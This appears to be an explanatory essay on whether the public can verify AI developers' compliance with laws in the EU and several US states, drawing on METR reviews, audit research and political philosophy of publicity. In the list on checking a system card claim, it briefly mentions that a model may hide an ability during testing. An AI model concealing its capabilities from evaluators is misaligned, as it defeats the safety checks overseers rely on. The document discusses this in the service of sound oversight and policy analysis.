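# How the Public Can Check Whether AI Developers Follow the Rules in Different Countries

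## What checking compliance involves and who can do it

Checking compliance with an AI rule means finding out whether an organisation that builds or uses an AI system did what the rule requires. Most of these rules are recent. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted general principles for trustworthy AI, and governments have since been turning similar principles into more specific rules. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, counted at least thirteen jurisdictions that enacted or strengthened such rules between 2019 and early 2026, from binding statutes in the European Union, California and South Korea to voluntary guidelines in India. The rules they examined most closely call for similar things, such as documented risk management, traceable testing and incident reports. Each of those rules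 also invites at least one kind of claim that independent checkers cannot verify with the access they usually get.

Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from companies' statements about themselves. Whether the public can learn more depends on who checks compliance, what they can see and what they are allowed to publish.

### The organisations involved

A *developer* trains an AI model and releases it or uses it internally. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek are developers. A *deployer* uses an AI system on or for other people, such as a hospital that reads scans with a model it bought or an immigration office that sorts applications with one. One company can be both. Duties to test for catastrophic risks fall on developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general models. Several laws identify these by the computing power used to train them, while *Frontier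 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

*Regulators* are the public authorities that apply the law by receiving reports, demanding documents, investigating and imposing penalties. *Auditors* examine an organisation from outside, against stated criteria, and report a conclusion. EU law also provides for outside examiners called notified bodies, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes as independent organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk systems. So far, outside examination of frontier models has mostly been done by a few specialists, including the nonprofit METR, and by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues distinguish *evaluation*, which measures what a system or an organisation is like,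 from *verification*, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. Even an excellent test of a model may not verify anything the company has said about it.

*Standards bodies*, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write technical documents that specify how to meet a requirement or test whether it has been met. They leave inspections to separate certifiers. Anthropic, for instance, holds an outside certification for ISO 27001, an information security standard, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

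### From a principle to a published finding

Nobody can test a company against the principle "AI should be safe" until a legislature turns it into a duty, for example that a developer must publish a plan for limiting severe risks and then follow it. The developer then claims that it has complied, and should have evidence for the claim, such as test logs, results, and a record of who approved the release and when. A checker compares the evidence with the claim and the duty and reaches a finding. Someone then publishes the finding with enough of the reasoning for readers to judge it.

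A principle does not become a checkable duty if its wording is too vague to establish a breach. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but it doesn't define a correct interpretation or say how to establish one. Seth and Sankarapu point out that visualisations which reveal little about how the model reached its answer would satisfy the letter of this requirement. A duty can also be weakened later if the company wrote it. California's frontier AI law holds companies to their own published commitments, which they can revise. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board writes that in February 2026 Anthropic all but removed from its safety policy the commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in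 place. Checking the company's later conduct against the revised policy will not reveal a breach of the original commitment.

Next, the company has to make a claim that could turn out to be false, unlike "We take safety seriously." A definite claim also needs the right kind of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The conclusion may still have been true. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it or if it goes further than its evidence can support, but they note that a fragile claim is not necessarily false.

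To determine whether a developer has complied, a checker needs access to the evidence. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the California law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

Lawsuits are another, limited way to get evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveyed all 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program for interpreting DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The party asking for access typically had to show that it needed the code to make its case, which is hard to do without seeing the code. One New Jersey court granted access after the defence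 pointed to a similar program whose code another court had ordered to be made public. An audit of that program's code had found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and did not appear in the published description.

Even when the earlier steps of a check succeed, the evaluator may be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore got METR's conclusions and an outline of what was missing, which is much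 better than no report but does not let them work through the reasoning.

All these failures look the same to outsiders. A company that ran no tests can put the same sentence on its website as one that ran good tests, passed a strict review and kept the review secret.

### Why companies' own reports dominate

Developers hold most of what a checker would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training data, safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests, much of which developers do not disclose. Cen and colleagues extend the list to seven items: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A plaintiff who obtained a model through a court order would still need machines to run it and specialists to test it.

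There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because the firm that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. A similar conflict of interest arose in the New Jersey DNA case, where the developer of TrueAllele had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. Those studies may have been sound, but a defendant without access could not tell, and some courts treated the studies as a reason to refuse access.

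### Who counts as the public

"The public can check" might mean that any citizen can check personally, and for some things they can. Anyone with an internet connection can see whether a developer has published a safety framework and, if the old versions are still online, compare this year's with last year's. But they can't tell from reading these documents whether the developer's staff followed them.

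Public checking might instead mean that any competent outsider can check, such as a university laboratory, a newspaper with technical help or a rival firm. To test a model themselves, these outsiders need access to it. Of the fifteen METR model evaluation reports listed alongside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Testing can also be expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) put the cost of one METR investigation, into an attack involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, at about $400,000 in usage credits, which OpenAI supplied free. In practice, the outsiders who can check may be limited to the few whom the company under examination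 is willing to help.

Checking compliance might also mean relying on a representative who can see what the public may not and whom citizens have reason to trust. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators need, among other things, expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company. METR's record of publicly disagreeing with Anthropic is a further reason for trust. There are also reasons for caution, several of which METR has disclosed itself. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships had affected the exercise. It had let companies drop out silently and had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes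 (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but under such terms readers cannot know how many unwelcome reviews were never published.

A regulator can be a representative of this kind, but the public can't necessarily check compliance just because the regulator can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a California approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify. This account is more favourable than ARI's, but the two are compatible, because an authority can have the power to verify without having the staff or the routine to do it. *Trust but Verify* itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. If the authority does check but publishes nothing,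 citizens see only whether it imposes penalties, and they can't tell whether the absence of a penalty means that the company complied or that nobody checked.

Some developers give officials and chosen testers more information than they give the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which allows vetted outside testers or government agencies to receive unredacted versions of its publications. This is sensible for details that would help someone build a weapon, but it serves citizens poorly when the government has its own stake, as it sometimes does. The Just Security essay cites the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models. Some commentators saw the decision as retaliation.

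### An example claim

Suppose a developer sells one model in the EU, California, Illinois and South Korea. The developer releases the model with a system card, a report on its abilities, tests and safeguards, and writes in it, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release, as our framework requires." The framework is the developer's own published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks. Dangerous capabilities include helping a person make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. To confirm the developer's statement, a checker would have to know six things.

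1. **Which version of the model.** One product name can cover several versions. Developers also update and retire models, and Cen and colleagues warn that this can leave nobody able to examine the one in question.
2. **Which tests.** "Biological risk evaluation" could describe a multiple-choice quiz or a month of laboratory trials. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers give enough detail for reviewers to judge whether a test is valid and relevant, especially where an easier task stands in for the real danger.
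3. **When.** "Before release" may mean before the public launch or before the company's own staff began to use the model, which can be much earlier. The date also determines which edition of the framework applied.
4. **What results.** These include the runs that went badly, since public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. A clean result has its limits as well: a model that hides an ability during testing leaves the same record as a model that lacks it.
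5. **What threshold.** The framework has to name the result that would trigger further safeguards, and informed people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15th were low, yet thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
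6. **Whether the released model is the one the developer tested.** Further training, new tools or looser filters can all arrive between the test and the launch. They can arrive afterwards too, and Brundage and colleagues caution that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

A citizen who only reads the published documents can confirm that the framework exists and calls for tests. A competent outsider can rerun some of the tests on the product that customers use, but this won't show them what testing the company did before launch or which version it tested. Finding that out requires seeing internal records, questioning staff and comparing the tested model with the one on sale. At present, only a regulator or a representative with deep access could do this.

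Even then, the finding would cover only compliance. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which establishes whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk. A developer whose framework requires only one weak test can pass a compliance review by running that test and reporting it honestly.

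## Why justice may require that compliance be publicly checkable

If a developer meets all its legal duties and a regulator confirms this but publishes nothing, nobody has broken a rule, but outsiders can't tell that the developer complied. Whether they have a legitimate complaint is the kind of question political philosophers discuss under the heading of *publicity*, the requirement that people who live under a set of rules can know what the rules are and how far others follow them.

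### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is "incompatible with publicity". The test is whether the person could still act on the principle after announcing it. The facts of the case can stay secret. *Publicity* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of police planning a surprise operation against a mafia. They can't announce the date, but that hardly makes the operation unjust, because they can openly defend the general principle that police may plan such operations in secret.

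A developer could therefore pass Kant's test while disclosing almost nothing. It can announce "We keep our test questions about biological weapons secret so that nobody learns from them" without defeating the purpose of the secrecy. The principle "We promise safety tests and skip them when a rival is about to release" fails the test, because nobody who knew about it would believe the promise. But the test doesn't help anyone find out which principle a particular company follows.

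The test also works poorly for judging principles. Passing it doesn't show that a principle is just, and almost any principle will pass if someone words it generally enough. In Kant's own examples, whether a principle passes depends partly on power. He thought a ruler with irresistible force could openly threaten rebels with death, since the announcement would not frustrate the ruler's purpose. By that reasoning, a company would also pass if it were so dominant that it could say "We drop our safety commitments whenever we like" and lose no customers. The philosopher David Luban suggested fixing this by counting self-defeat as a sign of injustice only when people would have morally good grounds for the resistance that defeats the principle. This seems right, but it requires knowing a good deal about what is just before applying the test.

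### Rawls's public rules

The political philosopher John Rawls's doctrine of public rules sets requirements for principles of justice that bear directly on compliance. It is distinct from his better-known doctrine of public reason, which limits the reasons citizens may give one another for using political power. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of the doctrine of public rules, we have weighty reasons to prefer principles that meet three conditions.

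1. The principles must not be self-effacing, which means that they must not depend for their success on people's ignorance of them. Each person knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and knows that the others know this.
2. They must be determinate and accessible. A determinate principle is clear enough to tell people what to do. An accessible one relies only on facts that people can actually obtain. It isn't enough that they would know what to do if they had the facts.
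3. Compliance must be "sufficiently verifiable to others". Rawls wanted institutions to be just and also wanted everyone to be able to recognise that they are.

Rawls relied on the second condition when he chose to measure people's shares by goods such as income rather than by welfare. Nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for citizens to apply a principle about it.

The third condition probably requires only that we can check how well people comply overall, since having everyone check everyone else would be impossible and unpleasant. For example, we can find out roughly how well people in general obey the duty not to litter, even though we can't find out whether a given person does, and that is enough for Rawls's purposes.

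Knowing how common compliance is overall isn't enough for every AI duty. A walk through a park is a fair test of whether people are littering, because litter is visible and each piece does little harm. But the public can't see when a developer skips a safety test, and only a few companies train frontier models. Knowing that most of them ran their tests is little reassurance if the remaining one releases a dangerous model. For duties of this kind, the public needs to know about each developer. Overall compliance rates are more useful for a duty that falls on thousands of deployers, such as telling job applicants that an AI system will screen them, and a sample of employers could show how common compliance is.

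Rawls's doctrine concerns the basic principles of a society, so applying it to a single statute about AI testing extends it. The doctrine also gives reasons only to prefer verifiable principles, and other considerations could outweigh those reasons.

### The dispute between Williams and Cohen

The doctrine is best known for its use in an argument about pay. Rawls's *difference principle* permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. On the usual reading, this allows high salaries that induce talented people to do more productive work. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, thought that people who really accepted the principle wouldn't hold out for the extra money. He argued that justice requires an *egalitarian ethos*, under which citizens let concern for the least advantaged guide their choice of work. He allowed for a reasonable degree of self-interest, which he called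 a personal prerogative, and for unusually burdensome jobs.

Andrew Williams replied in 1998 that nobody could tell whether people were living up to Cohen's ethos. To judge a surgeon who leaves medicine to paint, for example, we would need to know which of the jobs open to her would do most for the worst-off, whether her wish to paint falls within her prerogative, and whether surgery is a special burden for her. Her neighbours can't know all this, and she may not know it herself. Cohen's ethos therefore can't be a principle of justice if such principles have to be public rules.

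The same reasoning counts against an AI law that simply tells developers to do whatever they reasonably can to keep their models safe. To check compliance, an outsider would have to know what else the developer could have done, what it would have cost and how much it would have helped. A duty to run a named test before release and publish the result is far easier to check. But Williams's argument doesn't show that lawmakers should drop the vaguer duty, since they could instead make it easier to check by writing it more precisely or giving someone access to the facts.

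Williams's argument is weak where it moves from "nobody can verify this" to "justice doesn't require it". Lippert-Rasmussen (2008), in *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice*, doubts that Rawls held a publicity condition strong enough to exclude Cohen's view, and finds it hard to see how such a condition would follow from Rawls's reasons for publicity. He also thinks some versions of the difference principle could forbid incentive payments and still meet a more modest publicity condition. Williams's conclusion therefore needs independent reasons for wanting public rules, and Williams offered three.

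The argument from *political autonomy* is that people have a strong interest in understanding and freely endorsing the constraints they live under. To do this, they need to know what the rules require and whether the constraints they face result from other people following just rules or from other people cheating. Some philosophers deny that this interest is strong enough to limit what justice can require.

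According to the argument from *civic friendship*, citizens share a good when they maintain just institutions together. Rawls compared them to players in an orchestra. Players who couldn't hear one another would miss something valuable even if the audience heard a perfect performance, and citizens miss something similar if they can't see one another's contributions. It is less clear that this good depends on verification, since people may find civic friendship in other ways.

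Finally, the argument from *stability* is that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just, so visible compliance helps just institutions last. This is a psychological claim about what people believe, so a worthless but convincing safety certificate would support an institution as well as a real check would, at least until somebody exposed it. The other two arguments give a reason to want beliefs about compliance to be well founded. Of these, the argument from autonomy seems to apply more easily to AI. A person whose loan application a model has rejected has an interest in knowing whether the lender followed the rules, but her relationship with the lender is not much like the one between fellow musicians.

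### When good faith is enough

Cohen replied to Williams that justice often requires things nobody can verify. Suppose a society condemns men who, without good reason, leave women to do more of the housework. A husband refuses to wash up because his back hurts. To judge him, one would have to know how bad the pain is and how his other chores compare with his wife's. Yet it would be strange to conclude that justice doesn't apply to housework. Cohen's second case was wartime Britain, where people expected everyone to "do his bit". Nobody could have stated how much sacrifice this required, and some people couldn't tell whether they were doing enough. Cohen thought what mattered was a good-faith effort across society that worked reasonably well.

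These cases show that not every duty of justice has to be verifiable. Defenders of public rules can accept this and say that verification matters more as the burden of complying grows relative to the benefit. Sharing the washing up is a small burden. Wartime sacrifice may be a heavy one, but its benefit is enormous. When the burden is heavy and the benefit is less overwhelming, people have two reasons to want a public standard. Without one, conscientious people may give up more than justice requires, for example by taking a gruelling job when their prerogative would have allowed a pleasant one. People who make large sacrifices may also reasonably want assurance that others are doing their part and not exploiting them.

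The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply incomplete. The reply's defenders haven't said what should happen when costs and benefits are about equal, or how the reply relates to autonomy, civic friendship and stability. Applying the reply to AI raises another problem, because a few weeks of testing is a small burden on a developer compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. The reply therefore implies that good faith is enough, but many people would want proof in this case.

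The case for verification therefore depends on more than the ratio of costs to benefits. It is stronger when one failure can do great harm and when the people who would be harmed aren't the ones paying to prevent it. One developer who doesn't test might cause a disaster alone, whereas one person who shirked in wartime barely reduced the total effort. The person washing up also lives in the household that benefits, but a company that saves money by skipping a test leaves most of the risk to other people.

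Developers also have a fair interest in knowing whether their rivals obey the same rules, because a company that delays a release for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, argues that some duties of justice bind people only if others reciprocate, and that reciprocity is part of social justice itself, apart from any help it gives to stability. But he does not think all duties are conditional, because people owe some of them to third parties as well. A developer's duty not to endanger the public looks unconditional. If so, developers can reasonably ask to see whether their rivals comply, but they can't use a rival's secrecy to excuse breaking the rule themselves.

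### Whether the doctrine reaches AI companies

Rawls applied his principles to the *basic structure* of a single society, which is the way its major institutions, such as the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, fit together to shape people's rights and prospects. An AI company is not obviously part of that structure.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that AI systems fall under principles of justice when they shape how major social institutions work, such as by influencing who gets bail, welfare, housing or a loan. These systems can profoundly affect a person's life chances and compound inequalities that a just society tries to prevent. Gabriel concludes that anyone who introduces them must justify doing so publicly, and that a company's private goals are not sufficient grounds. He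 also argues that developers and deployers have a duty to test the systems before use and explain their performance in non-technical terms, so that citizens can debate them.

This argument supports explanation better than it supports verification. A company could test a bail algorithm and describe the results in plain language, yet leave readers with no way to check whether the description is true. Gabriel relies on Rawls's idea that the *grounds* of institutions should stand up to public scrutiny. To conclude from this that compliance should be checkable, one has to add the third condition of the doctrine of public rules.

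The argument also doesn't apply to every AI system. Rawls intended his principles for the design of major institutions, not for every decision made within them, and his support for private ownership leaves some room for trade secrets. The argument clearly covers a system that decides welfare claims, but not a photo-editing app. A privately owned search engine or chatbot that most of a population depends on is a harder case. Even where the argument applies, publicity doesn't automatically give every citizen a right to audit the system. A public register or a good summary might sometimes be enough.

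In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. By this definition, social media companies govern when they police speech or decide what people see, even though nobody elected them. Lazar argues that such power is in tension with individual liberty, equal standing and collective self-determination unless it is legitimate and in the right hands, and that reasonably competent members of the governed community must be able to determine that it meets both conditions. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the community at large, as well as to the individuals they affect.

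This account fits a developer that decides what its chatbot will refuse to discuss fairly well, but not one that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, since running a test doesn't govern anyone. In the second case, the state governs by making and enforcing the testing rule, and citizens should be able to tell whether it does so properly. They can hardly judge this without knowing something about whether companies comply. So Lazar's requirement still supports public checks on developers, but through the government's duty to its citizens.

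None of this helps people abroad very much. Someone in Kenya may use a model, or suffer from its misuse, after a Californian company has tested it under Californian law. She doesn't share a basic structure with the company, and she isn't a member of the community that made the law. Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start by assuming that global AI governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to extend publicity across borders, but that reason doesn't come from Rawls's doctrine. A simpler argument is that anyone a company exposes to a serious risk, wherever she lives, may ask for evidence that it has taken care. This seems plausible and doesn't depend on a shared society, but it is an argument about imposing risks and would need its own defence.

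### What publicity can cost

A rule that is easy to check may measure the wrong thing. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) discusses this problem for measures of fairness. One criterion for such a measure is publicity, which means that people must be able to understand and verify it so that they can hold institutions to account. Another is sensitivity to people's circumstances. Income is easy to verify, but two people with the same income look equally well off even if one has a disability that is expensive to live with. Lundgard argues that the single numbers common in machine learning, such as a model's predictive accuracy for each group, are also easy to verify but insensitive to people's circumstances. Philosophers who measure justice by people's resources think no measure can fully satisfy both criteria, while those who prefer to measure capabilities, meaning what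 people are actually able to do and be, think one can.

AI safety rules involve a similar trade-off. The rule "The model must score below 20% on this test" is easy to verify, but a model could pass and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. The rule "The developer must keep risk to an acceptable level" covers those dangers, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether the developer has complied. Lawmakers who cared only about verifiability would always choose the first rule, even though the second would sometimes be better.

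Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, gave a more radical argument against publicity. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. For example, some lies do more good than harm, but if everyone openly accepted this, the general feeling against lying would weaken. Sidgwick concluded that enlightened people should keep secret both such exceptions and the view that secret exceptions are permissible. By the same reasoning, a regulator might let one developer miss a testing deadline for a good reason and hide the decision so that other developers don't all ask for the same treatment.

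This violates Rawls's first condition, since the system works only if people don't know how it works. A utilitarian may not care about that, but Luban pointed out a practical problem. The argument holds only if the people who keep the secrets are wiser than the people they keep them from, and nothing about how societies choose their leaders guarantees this. If the secret-keepers were wrong, outsiders couldn't find out, because the secrecy would hide the evidence.

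Less drastic kinds of secrecy are easier to defend. US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response, because confirming it would reveal the secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as compatible with publicity if the public can debate the grounds for such refusals and procedural checks apply to them. Similarly, a law could let a regulator withhold details of a dangerous test if the law is public and someone reviews how the regulator uses it.

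Onora O'Neill doubts that openness produces trustworthiness. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that transparency reduces secrecy but needn't reduce deception, and that people who expect publication may write evasively. Some evidence suggests that openness can have bad effects. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) studied whether central banks should release the minutes of board meetings, and found that experts concerned about their careers were less likely to express dissent when the discussion was public. Daniel Naurin (2004) found that industry lobbyists in the European Union used more self-interested arguments in public than in private. An AI safety researcher who knows that her memo will be published might well leave out her most serious worry.

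John Stuart Mill was more optimistic, and thought that merely having to account for their conduct gives people a strong reason to act in ways they can defend, even to an audience that isn't expert. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size will depend on what an organisation has to publish. Test results and release dates seem safer to publish than records of internal disagreement. O'Neill's doubt is mostly a reason not to mistake publication for verification. A company can publish hundreds of pages that no outsider can check, and these would not satisfy Rawls's third condition.

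### The German voting machines

A court has applied a very demanding version of this standard to a computer system. In the 2005 German parliamentary election, about two million people voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and counted them with internal software. Germany's national metrology institute had tested sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused public requests for the test reports and the documents Nedap had supplied, citing the company's secrets. Two voters challenged the use of the machines.

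In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that this use had been unconstitutional. The German constitution requires elections to be public, and the court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and "without special expert knowledge". With the Nedap machines, voters saw a message that the machine had registered their vote but couldn't tell whether it had recorded the vote correctly. Election officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters and print the machine's totals, but neither step helped them detect software that assigned votes to the wrong party.

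The court did not think the other safeguards the government cited made up for the problem. Official testing came long before the vote, and only specialists could evaluate it. Seals, secure storage and criminal penalties were not enough either. The court held that even publishing the test reports and the source code would contribute little, since ordinary voters still couldn't check what happened to their votes. It was also concerned that a fault in one program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

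The court found a violation because citizens couldn't check whether the machines had counted correctly, even though there was no sign that any had miscounted. Without such a sign, it judged that any effect on the makeup of parliament was marginal at most and did not justify disturbing an elected body, so it let the election result stand. It did not ban electronic voting, and suggested machines that also print a paper record for the voter to inspect. A voting system can therefore use computers and still be verifiable, as long as checking it does not require trusting the computer. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, the 2005 election was the last parliamentary election in which German voters could use voting machines.

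The parallels with AI are close. A private company made the system, an official body tested a sample, trade secrecy kept the results from the public, and one fault could affect many people at once. But the ruling rests on the special place of elections in a democracy, where citizens hand power to their representatives, and it creates no general right to inspect products. The court also had an easy alternative, since anyone can read a paper ballot. No equally simple check can show whether a model can help someone make a virus. If the public had to rely only on checks that need no expertise, it could verify very little about frontier AI.

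Lazar's standard of a reasonably competent member of the community is therefore more realistic for most AI duties, provided the public can also rely partly on experts it has reason to trust. The stricter German standard still suits checks that need no expertise, such as whether a developer has published a required document.

### Questions for a compliance scheme

Rawls's doctrine and the objections to it suggest the following questions about any scheme for checking AI developers and deployers.

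- Do people know the rule and any exceptions to it, or does the scheme work only as long as they don't?
- Is the rule clear enough to establish a breach, and can a checker obtain the facts on which a breach depends?
- Does the scheme reveal whether each developer complied, or only how common compliance is? Which of these does the possible harm call for?
- Who can do the checking: any citizen, a competent outsider or a chosen representative? If it is a representative, what reason do other people have to believe the findings?
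- Does the check cover the system that people actually use, or only a sample that someone approved earlier?
- Has the rule become easy to verify by leaving out the danger it was meant to control?
- When information stays secret, can the public at least find out who decided this and on what grounds?
- Can people in other countries see the result if the system puts them at risk?

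## Finding the rule that applies and what it makes public

Before checking whether a developer followed the law, an outsider has to work out which law applied. That depends on what the organisation does, how large its model is, where people can use the model, and the date in question.

Most of the duties below fall on developers. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not "frontier developers", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital that buys a model to read scans therefore has no duties under that law, though it may have some in the EU as the deployer of a high-risk system.

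The size of a model or developer is harder to establish. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), including any later fine-tuning. The fullest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so some models are covered by the EU's strictest rules but not by the American ones. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so an outsider may be unable to prove that a law applies. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend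 better definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider the "external verifiability" of who is covered.

Official texts are safer than summaries for checking where a law applies and when it takes effect. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The Davis Wright Tremaine summary mentions only models that developers make available there, which would leave out a model that a company trains in New York and keeps for its own staff. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the law's effective date as 1 July 2027, but the statute gives 1 January 2027. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start date for Illinois's transparency reports. The statute sets the 2028 date for the safety framework and the audit, but its paragraph on transparency reports has no date, so that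 paragraph seems to apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. A journalist relying on either of the later dates might not look for a document that was already due.

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, and for AI systems, the products that people use for a particular purpose.

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises compliance, could begin enforcement one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model,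 adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Authorities get the technical documentation only on request, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Of these four items, only the training summary has to be public. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an official template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the kinds of sources the summary covers, including public and private datasets, data scraped from the internet, user data and synthetic data. Anyone can check whether a summary exists and whether the provider filled in each part, but they can't tell from it whether the provider left out a dataset. The summary also contains nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities.

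Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. The report is close to what a checker would want, but the public doesn't receive it. Signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". If no summary appears, an outsider can't tell whether the company broke its commitment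 or decided none was needed.

The European Union has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the main duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

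The delay also affects the EU's register of high-risk systems, which is mostly public. The amendment did not change the date when the registration article takes effect, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so providers have little to register before then. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can read. The public would therefore see little in the register about the immigration office that sorts applications with a model.

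The amendment also made part of the register less informative. A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the high-risk list if it decides the system poses no significant risk, but it still has to register. Originally, the entry had to summarise the provider's reasons and name the countries where the system was available. The European Union deleted both requirements to cut costs, while describing registration as crucial for "public accountability". The public will still see which exemption a provider claims, but only national authorities can ask for the assessment behind it.

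The amendment requires the AI Office to publish its final decision when it investigates a system whose maker also built the underlying model, even if it closes the case without finding a breach. This lets outsiders distinguish a company that the office investigated and cleared from one it never investigated. However, these provisions cover only systems, not the separate duties on models.

### Three American states

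SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

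The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

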